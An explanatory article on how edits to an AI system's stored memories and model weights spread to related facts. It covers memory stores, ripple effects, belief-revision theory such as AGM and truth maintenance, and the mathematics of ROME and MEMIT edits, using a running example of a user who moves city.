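# Editing memories in a connected AI memory system: why changing one element can cascade through associated memories

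## What it means to edit a memory in an AI system

Memory editing means deliberately changing one thing that an AI system has stored, such as a fact about the world or a note about a user. Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Many are agents, in which the language model works in a loop with tools and can look things up, send messages and carry on a task for days or months. Making a single change is usually easy, but stored memories are linked, so it's harder to work out what else should change. When a person moves to another city, some of what the system has stored about them should also change and most of it should not, but the edit itself doesn't show which is which.

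### Weights and stores

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. The knowledge held in these weights is the system's weight memory, and everything the model can state without looking it up comes from there. Weight memory has no separate record for each fact. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as information held in the statistical patterns of the weights, which the model draws on implicitly as it computes.

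A memory store holds records outside the model, such as notes, facts, summaries and whole conversations, which the agent can write and read. Hu and colleagues stress that these records are discrete, so a person can read and change a single one. Some stores keep their records in a flat collection, while others link them in a graph or arrange them in layers. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), the dominant design is the vector database, which finds records that are close in meaning to a query. Many records are derived memories, which the agent has produced from earlier ones, for example by condensing a month of chats into a short profile of the user.

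*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) puts both places into one formula, which in slightly simplified form reads:

y ~ f_θ( x ⊕ ψ(M; q) )

Here y is the output, x the agent's current input, f the language model and θ its weights. M is the store, q a search query, and ψ(M; q) what the search returns. The sign ⊕ means combining the input with the search results, usually by pasting the retrieved text into the model's prompt. Editing weight memory changes θ, which the model uses to produce every later output. Editing a store changes M but not θ, so it affects an answer only if the search returns the changed record.

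Editing an external memory store means inserting, updating or deleting records, as in any database. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that overwrite the old value, systems that mark it inactive but keep it as evidence, and systems that keep every version open to later queries. A fact stored in a model's weights has no separate record to overwrite. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, distinguishes global updating, which takes a lot of computation and is prone to catastrophic forgetting (the loss of things learned earlier), from localized updating, which confines the change. The best-known local method is ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). It applies a small calculated correction, called a rank-one update, to a single weight matrix, and can make a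 GPT model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

### Why people edit memories

The most obvious reason to edit a memory is that it is wrong. A model may have picked up something false in training, or an agent may have recorded its user's words incorrectly. The other common reason is that a fact that was right when the system stored it can go out of date. Retraining a large model for each such case would cost far too much, so researchers are interested in changing one fact at a time.

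Correcting a memory and updating it look alike from outside, but only an update leaves an old record that is still true of the past. If a user has moved away from Sydney, the Sydney record can still answer a question about last year, but if the user never lived there, the record is wrong for every date. Nguyen and colleagues warn against handling both cases with a single rule that the newest record always takes precedence. They also describe a case where neither record should be replaced, because the two seem to conflict but each is true in its own context, such as a weekday address and a weekend address.

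People also edit memories to remove information. A user may want a private detail deleted, and a developer may want a model to lose hazardous material, such as instructions for making a weapon. Of these edits, removal leaves the least room for error because the system may keep derived memories, which are conclusions it drew from the deleted information. For example, if a user asks an assistant to delete a food allergy, the assistant may delete the record but keep the conclusion "avoid restaurants that cook with peanuts", and anyone who reads it can work out the allergy. Nguyen and colleagues describe the problem more generally, noting that a claim in a user's profile may stay active after the conversation that supported it is gone.

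### Facts as triples, and a home city

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Suppose an assistant has worked for a user named Ana for a year and holds these five:

- (Ana, home city, Sydney)
- (Ana, time zone, Sydney time)
- (Ana, commute time, 35 minutes)
- (Ana, nearest pharmacy, a shop in Newtown)
- (Ana, food allergy, peanuts)

Ana then moves to San Francisco. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, introduce their work on outdated agent memory with the same move, which puts records of restaurant suggestions and commuting assumptions in doubt. *MEME*, a benchmark for memory systems (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026), also opens with a change of city, which makes records of commute time and nearby facilities unreliable.

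In this notation, an edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the object, so (Ana, home city, Sydney) becomes (Ana, home city, San Francisco). *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls this a modification and distinguishes it from an injection, which adds a fact that the model did not hold before. Some relations, such as date of birth, allow only one object, but others, such as allergies, allow several. Adding shellfish to Ana's allergies must therefore leave peanuts in place.

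The object of one triple can be the subject of another, as San Francisco is in (Ana, home city, San Francisco) and (San Francisco, time zone, Pacific Time). If every subject and object becomes a point and every relation a labelled arrow, the result is a knowledge graph. Following "home city" from Ana and then "time zone" from San Francisco gives Ana's time zone in two steps. Public knowledge graphs are huge. The test facts in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) come from one with about 21 million triples, 4.8 million entities and 824 kinds of relation.

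A store may contain such a graph, but a language model does not, at least not in a form that one could print out. Cohen and colleagues assume a graph that represents the model's knowledge, and they check whether a given triple belongs to it by asking the model questions. The arrows in a knowledge graph also do not show dependencies, meaning directed links from one memory to another whose validity rests on the first. Ana's home city and her allergy are each one step away from her, yet neither depends on the other, whereas her time zone depends on her home city. Her commute time depends on where she lives, where she works and how she travels.

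### How the edit goes wrong

After Ana's move, her home city should be San Francisco and her time zone Pacific Time. The system should stop treating her old commute and pharmacy as current, even if nobody has supplied new ones yet. Her allergy record should not change.

An edit can fail because the system doesn't make an implied change, which is a change in another memory that the edit logically requires. For example, after an edit changes Ana's home from Sydney to San Francisco, the system might correctly say where she lives but still book her a call for nine in the morning, Sydney time. Cohen and colleagues use the example of the footballer Lionel Messi. If a model is told that he now plays for a different team, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may also have to change. They tested three editing methods on five language models and found that methods that were good at changing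 the requested fact often failed to make the implied changes.

An edit can also cause interference, which is a change the edit does not call for. For example, the assistant might learn Ana's new city but then name shellfish as her allergy, or no allergy at all. Weight memory is vulnerable to interference because the same numbers serve many facts. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026), a study of models of up to 8 billion parameters, gives the example of an update to a political fact that alters a model's answer about an unrelated musical fact. In a store, changing one row of a table does not affect the next row. But many agents keep a user's details together in a paragraph and have a language model rewrite all of it, so the model could drop Ana's allergy while updating her address. Wang and colleagues note in *PACMI* that repeated rewriting of this kind can introduce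 errors.

A stale dependent is a memory still in use after the information it was based on has changed. If the assistant records Ana's move but keeps the Newtown pharmacy, it sends her next prescription to a shop across the Pacific from her new home. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. In its example, an agent has stored that the user is free on Friday afternoon and has concluded that a review at 3pm is feasible. Before the agent schedules the review, the user mentions a flight that afternoon. The agent revises the record of the user's availability but keeps its conclusion about the review, because nothing the user said directly contradicts it. It then confirms a meeting that cannot take place. Search makes the problem worse because an outdated record can remain as close in meaning to a query as it was before the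 change. The Newtown record, for example, is still the best match for a query about Ana's pharmacy.

The two categories are worth distinguishing, though they can overlap. A time zone that isn't updated and is then used to schedule a call is both a missed implied change and a stale dependent. The system can infer Ana's new time zone from the edit, so failing to update it is a failure of reasoning. Her new commute can't be inferred from anything in memory, so the best the system can do is stop relying on the old 35-minute figure and ask her.

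### Two meanings of "ripple effect"

The literature has one name, ripple effect, for what an edit does to other facts, and it uses the name for opposite things. Wang, Gu and colleagues write the facts that a model holds after an edit as:

F' = F + ΔF + R(ΔF)

F is the set of facts before the edit, ΔF is the requested change, and R(ΔF) is the ripple effect, everything else that changed along with it. (The plus signs are loose, since replacing Sydney removes a fact as well as adding one.) They treat R(ΔF) as damage that a good editing method should eliminate completely. They measure it by scoring the model on facts outside the edit, before and after, and taking the difference.

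Cohen and colleagues also use the symbol R, but for the set of triples that the model must inject, modify or delete to match the world after the edit. By this definition, an editor that leaves every fact except the edited one untouched has failed. The size of the set is the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be severe, because the Colosseum's country and the city's language would also have to change, whereas giving the musician Prince a new sibling would affect far fewer facts.

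The R in the formula therefore lists what an edit did change, while the R of Cohen and colleagues lists what it should change. For Ana, the R of Cohen and colleagues includes the time zone whether or not the system updates it, and never includes the allergy. The R in the formula includes the allergy if the edit disturbed it, and omits the time zone if the system failed to update it. Baser and colleagues add to the confusion by repeating the formula, citing Cohen and colleagues for the term, and defining it as unintended change, though they grant that some ripple effects may help a model generalize. It is safer to split R(ΔF) into implied changes and interference, and to check which of them each paper counted. A good edit makes all of the implied changes and causes no interference.

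### The tests of an edit

Researchers who edit weights have settled on four questions, under a shifting set of names.

| Question | Usual names | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Does the edit take? | reliability, efficacy | "Ana's home city is…" gives San Francisco |
| Does it hold under rephrasing? | generalization, generality, paraphrase | "Where does Ana live these days?" gives the same |
| Do its consequences follow? | portability | "What time zone is Ana in?" gives Pacific Time |
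| Does the rest stay put? | locality, specificity | "What is Ana allergic to?" still gives peanuts |

*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) defines reliability as the average of 1{argmax_y f_θe(y | x_e) = y_e} over the edited queries x_e. The bracket equals 1 when the likeliest answer of the edited model f_θe is the new target y_e, and 0 otherwise. Generality is the same average over reworded queries. Locality is the average of 1{f_θe(y | x_u) = f_θ(y | x_u)} over unrelated queries x_u, where f_θ is the model before editing. Locality therefore measures whether answers stayed the same, not whether they are correct. If the model had Ana's allergy wrong before an unrelated edit, giving the same wrong answer afterward still counts as a success.

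Portability came later than the other measures, when *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced it to test whether an edit carries over to related content. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) describes two common ways to build the questions. One reverses the relation (who lives in San Francisco?), and the other goes a step further along the graph (which party does the new president belong to?). *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) found that many studies still left portability out, and recommended separately checking that the edited model can still do general tasks. That check catches failures that the four questions may miss. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that some edited models repeat themselves, or give the new answer whenever the subject comes up, which would mean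 replying "San Francisco" to almost any question about Ana.

Memory stores need the same tests in another form. *PACMI* scores over-invalidation, where a system retires a record that was still good, and under-invalidation, where it leaves an affected record in place. It scores the state of the records separately from the final answer because either can be right while the other is wrong. For removals, Jung and colleagues give credit only if the system could recall the fact before the user asked to delete it and stops reporting it afterwards. Without the first condition, a system that had never stored the fact would pass.

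All of these scores depend on first sorting memories into those an edit should change and those it should not. If someone mistakenly puts Ana's time zone in the second group, an edit that correctly changes it will count as damage.

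## Which related memories ought to change

Deciding which memories an edit should change is a problem in belief revision, the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something that conflicts with them. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on belief revision since at least the 1970s and have arrived at two standards. One requires that the beliefs left after a change fit together, and the other requires that each of them still have a reason behind it. The two standards lead to the same result for most of what an assistant knows about Ana, but to different results for her pharmacy.

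### Changing as little as possible

The best-known theory of belief revision is AGM, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985 and which carries their initials. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, survey the theory and what came before it. In AGM, an agent's beliefs form a set K of sentences that also contains everything that follows from them. If Cn means "all logical consequences of", then K = Cn(K). The agent can do three things with a sentence α:

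- Expansion, K + α = Cn(K ∪ {α}), adds α and whatever follows from it, without checking for contradictions.
- Contraction, K − α, gives up α and enough other beliefs that α no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K * α, adds α and keeps the whole set consistent.

The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two operations:

K * α = (K − ¬α) + α

The sign ¬ means "not". To accept that Ana lives in San Francisco, the agent first gives up whatever implies that she doesn't, including the belief that her only home city is Sydney. Then it adds the new belief and what follows from it.

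AGM also has postulates, which are conditions that any rational revision should meet. The Success postulate requires the agent to accept the new information, and the Consistency postulate requires a result without contradictions, unless the new information is itself contradictory. Others express the idea of minimal change. For example, if the new information doesn't conflict with K, the agent should keep everything in K.

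Minimal change often leaves several ways to resolve a conflict. Almeida and Casals adapt an example in which an agent believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. The agent infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal, then learns that it is in Brazil. Dropping any one of the three original beliefs removes the conflict, so the agent could keep any of three pairs. Maxichoice contraction keeps a single pair. Full meet contraction keeps only what all the pairs have in common, which here is none of the three beliefs. Partial meet contraction lies between the two, with the agent picking the pairs it favours and keeping what they share.

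Full meet contraction is even more drastic on AGM's closed sets. If the new information conflicts with K, only that information and its consequences remain, so the system would lose Ana's allergy along with her old address. This result satisfies the postulates, so they are not enough by themselves to prevent such losses.

Epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up, narrows the choice. Suppose the assistant accepts that Ana lives in San Francisco but still believes that she keeps Sydney time. It could restore consistency either by changing her time zone to Pacific Time or by deciding that San Francisco keeps Sydney time. It avoids the second, absurd change only if it ranks geography above its notes on one user's schedule. Almeida and Casals point out that AGM gives little guidance on where to get such a ranking.

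AGM's original postulates also don't constrain how one revision should depend on those before it. New information takes priority when it arrives but loses that status as soon as it is in the set. If a later message suggests that Ana is back in Sydney, the postulates don't determine how firmly her earlier correction should hold. Later theorists addressed this by ranking possible worlds (complete ways things might be) by plausibility and proposing different rules for updating the ranking. Conservative revision promotes only the most plausible worlds in which the new information is true. Moderate revision ranks every world in which it is true above all the others, and radical revision permanently rules the others out. An agent that updates its memory store every day needs some policy of this kind.

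### Keeping the reasons

Some years before AGM, Jon Doyle at MIT took a different approach in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (1978). He described a truth maintenance system, a component that stores a program's deductions for later use. Each belief is a node, marked IN if the program believes it and OUT if it doesn't. De Kleer (1986) stresses in *An Assumption-based TMS* that not believing something differs from believing that it is false.

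A node is IN because of a justification, which has an in-list and an out-list of other nodes. According to the lecture slide *Representing Justifications with Support Lists*, a justification is valid if every node in its in-list is IN and every node in its out-list is OUT. A node can have several justifications, each a different way to derive it. This is the origin of alternative support, the independent evidence that keeps a memory valid after one of its premises fails.

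Some of Ana's memories could look like this in Doyle's system:

| Memory | Must be IN | Must be OUT |
|---|---|---|
| Home is Sydney | Ana gave a Sydney address | Ana has moved to San Francisco |
| Home is San Francisco | Ana has moved to San Francisco | |
| Time zone is Sydney time | Home is Sydney | |
| Time zone is Pacific Time | Home is San Francisco | |
| Use the Newtown pharmacy (justification 1) | Home is Sydney; the shop is the closest to her Sydney address | |
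| Use the Newtown pharmacy (justification 2) | Ana asked to keep this shop, where her mother collects for her | |
| Allergic to peanuts | Ana mentioned the allergy | |

The lecture slide *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* gives the steps that the program follows whenever it adds a justification. In Ana's case they run as follows:

1. Ana says that she has moved, and the program adds her statement as a justification for "Ana has moved to San Francisco".
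2. The program lists that node and everything that depends on it, directly or through other nodes. The list contains both home cities, both time zones and the pharmacy. The allergy isn't on it, so the program never touches the allergy.
3. For each node on the list, the program looks for a valid justification. "Home is Sydney" has none now, because a node in its out-list has come IN. It goes OUT and takes Sydney time with it, while San Francisco and Pacific Time come IN.
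4. The pharmacy record loses justification 1. If Ana never asked to keep the shop, the record goes OUT. If she did, justification 2 is still valid and the record survives the move.
5. If any node that is now IN stands for a contradiction, the program traces it back to the assumptions that produced it and revises one of those. This is dependency-directed backtracking.

The record remains because it is about which pharmacy to use. A record that the Newtown shop is Ana's *nearest* pharmacy would go OUT whatever she had asked for, because her request doesn't change how far away the shop is.

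Doyle also required that support not be circular. An agent can easily break this rule by summarizing its own records. Suppose it writes the Newtown shop into a profile of Ana and later updates the pharmacy record from that profile. The two records will still appear to support each other after Ana moves, even though neither has any other support.

The program keeps a belief and its justifications when the belief goes OUT, so if Ana returns to Sydney, it can restore her old time zone without deriving it again.

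### Labelling beliefs with their assumptions

Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time and has to keep it consistent. De Kleer's version drops that requirement. It labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that imply it, and marks any set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction as a nogood.

Let S be the assumption that Ana lives in Sydney, F that she lives in San Francisco, W that she works at her Sydney office, and K that she wants to keep the Newtown shop. The record of her Sydney time zone has the label {S}, and the record of her 35-minute commute has {S, W}. The pharmacy record's label contains two sets, {S} and {K}, because either assumption alone supports it. Since Ana has only one home city, {S, F} is a nogood.

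A belief holds in a situation if at least one set in its label is contained in the assumptions made there. Before the move, the assumptions are {S, W, K}, and all three beliefs hold. Afterwards, they are {F, K}, which contains {K} but neither {S} nor {S, W}, so only the pharmacy record holds. The system doesn't have to retract anything, and it can go back to the old assumptions to answer a question about last year.

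The labels also limit how far a contradiction spreads. In classical logic, one contradiction lets you prove anything. De Kleer gives an example with two assumptions, A and C, where A leads to b, C leads to d, and b and d together lead to e. If b and d turn out to be incompatible, {A, C} becomes a nogood and only e loses its support, while b remains usable under A and d under C. De Kleer recommends the method for tasks that explore a reasonable fraction of the possible solutions. An assistant usually doesn't need to explore that many to know where a user lives.

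### Reasons against coherence

Suppose Ana never asked to keep the Newtown shop. Under Doyle's standard, the pharmacy record should go because the only reason for it is gone. AGM doesn't require the agent to drop it. Living in San Francisco and using a pharmacy in Newtown is impractical but not contradictory, and minimal change favours keeping the record. Many stale dependents don't contradict the new information, so a consistency check won't find them.

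Almeida and Casals trace the gap to the way AGM represents beliefs, which doesn't mark whether the agent derived a belief or learned it directly. Some later theories instead use belief bases, which are finite lists of explicit beliefs from which the agent derives the rest. This helps only while the pharmacy choice remains a derivation. If the agent saves the choice as its own record, as agents do when they store conclusions without the reasons for them, it becomes another explicit belief and can remain after its premise is gone.

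Doyle's standard can use only the reasons somebody recorded. If Ana's request to keep the shop was never saved, the system retires a record it should have kept. The problem is worse for weight memory because a model's weights don't come with a list of justifications for each fact, so anyone judging an edited model has to rely mainly on whether its answers cohere.

### Where logic runs out

For many edits, coherence doesn't settle which related memories should change. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) considers an edit that changes the winner of the 1998 Most Valuable Player award in the NBA, the American basketball league, from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller. The model could now also believe that Jordan and the Chicago Bulls missed that year's finals, that Miller played for the Bulls, or that the slogan "Be like Mike" was "Be like Reggie". Logic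 permits all of these changes but requires none of them. The right changes depend largely on why Miller won, which the edit doesn't specify. If the voters simply preferred him, almost everything else can stay the same, but if Jordan was injured all season, much of it has to change.

Nishi and colleagues call knowledge editing relatively ill-defined, citing two papers from the University of North Carolina. One of them, *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024), sets out twelve open problems and concludes that the task is severely underspecified. The problem closest to the basketball case is that new information can fit many possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and it's unclear what probability the model should give to each. Hase and colleagues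 note that simple edits can also leave many possibilities open, especially edits that only deny something. For example, learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't tell you where the prime minister lives now.

The right response also depends on the model's existing beliefs, since two agents with different beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An assistant with a stored memory that Ana works from home should react differently to her move than one with a memory that she goes to an office, so a test with only one set of correct answers can't grade both fairly.

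Another of the twelve problems is missing context. An edit usually consists of a prompt and a new answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source or evidence. Hase and colleagues point out that people may want a model to accept a correction from its developer but resist a falsehood from an untrustworthy user. AGM's Success postulate also ignores source and evidence, since it requires an agent to accept any new claim. In part of *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, Booth and Varzinczak (2026) drop this postulate so that an agent can put a claim on hold. Their example is the news that someone's five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles, which sounds absurd until the agent learns that the King visited a local school that day.

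The second paper, *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024), addresses the prior question of whether standards of rationality apply to language models at all, and doesn't call editing ill-defined. Hofweber and colleagues argue that these standards generally don't apply to a model trained only to predict text, because such a model aims to match its training data, contradictions included. They can apply once further training has given the model the aim of being truthful. Even then, an edit is a change from outside rather than something the model does for a reason, so rules about responding properly to evidence don't cover it, but the model's beliefs should still be coherent afterwards.

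This at least gives a tester something to measure. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a claim p, meaning how strongly it believes p, from its answers to the question whether p is the case:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of answers that agree, such as "yes", and ds(p) is the total probability of answers that disagree. Suppose an edited model gives 0.6 to agreeing that Ana lives in San Francisco, 0.2 to disagreeing, and the rest to evasive replies. Its credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and coherence requires a credence of 0.25 in the claim that she doesn't live there. The measure assumes that the model isn't lying. It also can't be used to choose between two coherent sets of beliefs, so a model that placed San Francisco in Sydney's time zone could still score well.

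### Tests whose answers are fixed in advance

One reply to these objections is to test edits in a small artificial world, where the designers decide what depends on what. Hase and colleagues built one from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They made some relations depend on others, so that where a person studied affects their likely occupation. They then generated a corpus of 204 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about this world and trained an 83-million-parameter model on it from scratch.

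For the correct answers they used a Bayesian model, a statistical model that updates its probabilities by counting evidence. To find the probability that someone is an architect, it averages over the schools that person may have attended:

p(architect) = Σ p(architect | school) × p(school)

If an edit makes it 95% likely that someone went to a certain school, and 60% of its students become architects, that school contributes 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 to the total probability that he became an architect. So even when an edit only makes a fact more or less likely, the fact has an exact correct new probability.

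Hase and colleagues then edited the language model with a light form of fine-tuning that changes its weight matrices by rank-one corrections. For the edits that should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the share of answers matching the Bayesian model was:

| Question about | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact | 97% | 1% |
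| The edited relation, for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent relation, for another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edits barely interfered with other subjects, but they produced almost none of the implied changes. In one case, an edit changed a woman's place of study. That should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but it didn't. The result is clear for this model and editing method, but the model is tiny, at 83 million parameters, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better. They also chose the dependencies by hand, which nobody can do for all the facts stored in a commercial model.

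Nishi and colleagues remove the uncertainty. They arrange 2,048 made-up entities in circular orders and train a model on which entity stands one to four places from another in each direction. If an edit changes an entity's immediate neighbour, the facts about more distant neighbours must change to match. Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits benchmark uses real facts but also tests only consequences that Hase and colleagues class as certain. These tests can show that an edit has failed, but they leave out the kind of question that made the basketball case hard.

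Another reply is to test with changes that have really happened. Hase and colleagues observe that nearly all evaluations turn a true fact into a false one, so the tester has to imagine what else would be different. They suggest using events from after a model's training data ends, though they doubt that such events represent older facts that a model has misunderstood. If Ana has really moved, a tester can ask her about her commute instead of working out which possible world her move leads to.

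## How an edit to a model's weights reaches other facts

Many facts share the same weights, so editing one fact can interfere with others. For the best-known editing methods, a short formula gives the size of this interference at the edited layer.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Models such as GPT are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL, 28 in GPT-J). Each layer adds two things to the vector. Its attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward module then transforms the vector of a single token. Leaving out some minor terms, the feed-forward module computes:

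k = σ(W_in x)

v = Wk

Here x is the incoming vector, W_in the module's first matrix, σ a simple nonlinear function, W the second matrix, and v the vector the module adds. Meng and colleagues, who developed ROME, treat k as a key and v as the value W returns for it. At the last token of "Space Needle", k is a pattern of activity that identifies the Space Needle, and v carries some of what the model has learned about it, such as its city. Attention modules in later layers then copy this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

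*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting edits, distinguishes two versions of this idea. In one, each neuron has its own key and value, so a layer has a fixed number of entries. In the other, which ROME uses, the whole pattern k is the key, so there are infinitely many possible keys. Keys in this second version can match partially because W is linear. If one key is partly made up of another, its output contains the same proportion of the other key's value, so an edit to that value also changes the output.

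The key also identifies the subject rather than a single fact about it. GPT models process text from left to right, so the key at the last token of Ana's name can't depend on the words that follow. "Ana lives in" and "Ana is allergic to" therefore produce the same key, and the later layers have to pick out the right property from a shared value.

### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

ROME changes one layer, so its user has to choose which. Meng and colleagues made the choice with causal tracing, which puts the same prompt through the model three times:

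1. In the clean run, they record all the model's internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject's tokens, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one recorded vector, at one token and one layer. If the right answer becomes more likely again, that vector carried information about the fact.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the outputs of the feed-forward modules in ten neighbouring layers at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for the attention modules. They therefore used ROME to edit a feed-forward module in the middle of the model, in layer 18.

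Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict how well an edit at that layer would work. Edits at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, worked slightly less well for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

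Hase and colleagues found that ROME scored above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, which may have left little for tracing to predict. But they got the same result when they scored rephrased prompts and neighbouring facts, and when they used other editing methods. Tracing was no better at showing where to erase a fact. It helped most in an artificial task that used the same noisy inputs as tracing, where it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

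They propose that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Later case studies by Benz and colleagues fit this explanation. In GPT-2 XL, tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how they worded the prompt. They also used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. Before the edit, nothing related to South Africa appeared among the model's ten most likely next tokens until layer 39, but after it, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24. If the edit had rewritten the original memory, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. These are single examples in a model from 2019, but they suggest that ROME adds a strong new signal and leaves much of the old memory in place.

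Causal tracing is still useful for choosing the token. ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other positions, consistent with the tracing results. To choose the layer, it is better to try edits at several layers and compare the results.

### The ROME update

Once the layer is fixed, ROME looks for a new matrix W' that returns the new value for the subject's key and otherwise fits the model's existing keys and values as closely as possible. The solution is:

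W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The symbols mean:

- W and W' are the module's second matrix before and after the edit.
- k* is the subject's key, averaged over several short texts that end with the subject's name.
- v* is the new value. ROME finds it by searching for a vector that makes the model give the new answer while barely changing how it completes "[subject] is a".
- Wk* is what the layer currently returns for k*, so v* − Wk* is the change that the edit needs.
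- C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the model's existing keys. It records how strongly each pair of key components tends to be active together, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- Λ is a column vector that points in the direction of the needed change.
- ᵀ turns a column into a row, or swaps the rows and columns of a matrix.

Nobody has a list of the keys that a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C by running Wikipedia articles through the model and collecting 100,000 keys, one for each token.

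The formula comes from least squares, which minimizes total squared error. ROME assumes that W is already the best fit to the old keys K and their values V, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Requiring W'k* = v* adds one term, giving W'KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W' − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update. Substituting this update into W'k* = v* gives the formula for Λ. The denominator of Λ is a single number, and if it is very small, the update becomes very large and can make the whole model collapse.

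### How much of the edit reaches another fact

To find the effect on another subject with key k', multiply both matrices by k' and subtract:

W'k' − Wk' = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk' = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k') / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The fraction at the end is a single number that measures how much the two keys overlap. Every other subject therefore receives the same change as the edited one, multiplied by its own overlap. An overlap of 1 passes on the whole change, 0 passes on none, and a negative overlap pushes the output in the opposite direction.

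Real keys have thousands of components, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a model has learned about Ana and another user, Ben. Ana's key is k* = (1, 0) and Ben's is k' = (0.6, 0.8). If C is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it drops out of the formula:

overlap = (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8) / (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 0.6

So 60% of the change to Ana's value also reaches Ben's. Now let C = [[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]]. Its inverse is [[1, −0.6], [−0.6, 1]] divided by 0.64, and the 0.64 cancels:

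overlap = (1 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8) / 1 = 0.12

Only 12% reaches Ben. The 0.6 in this C means that the two components are usually active together in the model's keys, as they are in Ben's. The update therefore responds to the first component and subtracts part of the second, so it has less effect on keys that follow the usual pattern. Using C in this way reduces the total disturbance across the keys that went into it.

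C can't protect each key individually. Suppose a third user, Carla, has the key (0.8, −0.6), which goes against the usual pattern. With the identity matrix, Carla's value would change 80% as much as Ana's. With the second C, it would change 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.16 times as much.

C also can't separate facts that have the same key, because their overlap is 1 whatever C is. When an edit changes Ana's home city, the whole change reaches the value that the model also uses for her time zone and allergy. Whether the model still recalls the allergy correctly depends on the choice of v* and on how later layers use it. The formula doesn't represent which facts depend on the home city, so it can't direct the change towards the time zone and away from the allergy.

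A change in one layer's output doesn't always change the model's answer, since the old answer may still be the most likely. Meng and colleagues tested this on neighbouring facts, which share a relation and an answer with the edited one. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, for example, the Louvre's location is a neighbouring fact. After a single ROME edit, the share of prompts about neighbouring facts on which the model preferred the right answer to the edit's new one fell from 78.1% to 75.4% in GPT-2 XL, and from 83.0% to 78.9% in GPT-J. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced it to 40.4% and 10.3%, respectively. A single ROME edit does little damage to neighbouring facts on average, though the average could hide greater damage to a few facts with a large overlap.

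### Many edits at once

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which makes thousands of edits at once and spreads them over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J.

For each fact, MEMIT first computes the vector the subject would need after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then changes layer 3 to supply about a sixth of the difference between the current vector and that target, for every fact in the batch. This changes the input to every later layer, so MEMIT runs the subjects through the model again and measures the remaining difference. Layer 4 supplies about a fifth of that, layer 5 a quarter of what then remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest, so no single layer has to change very much.

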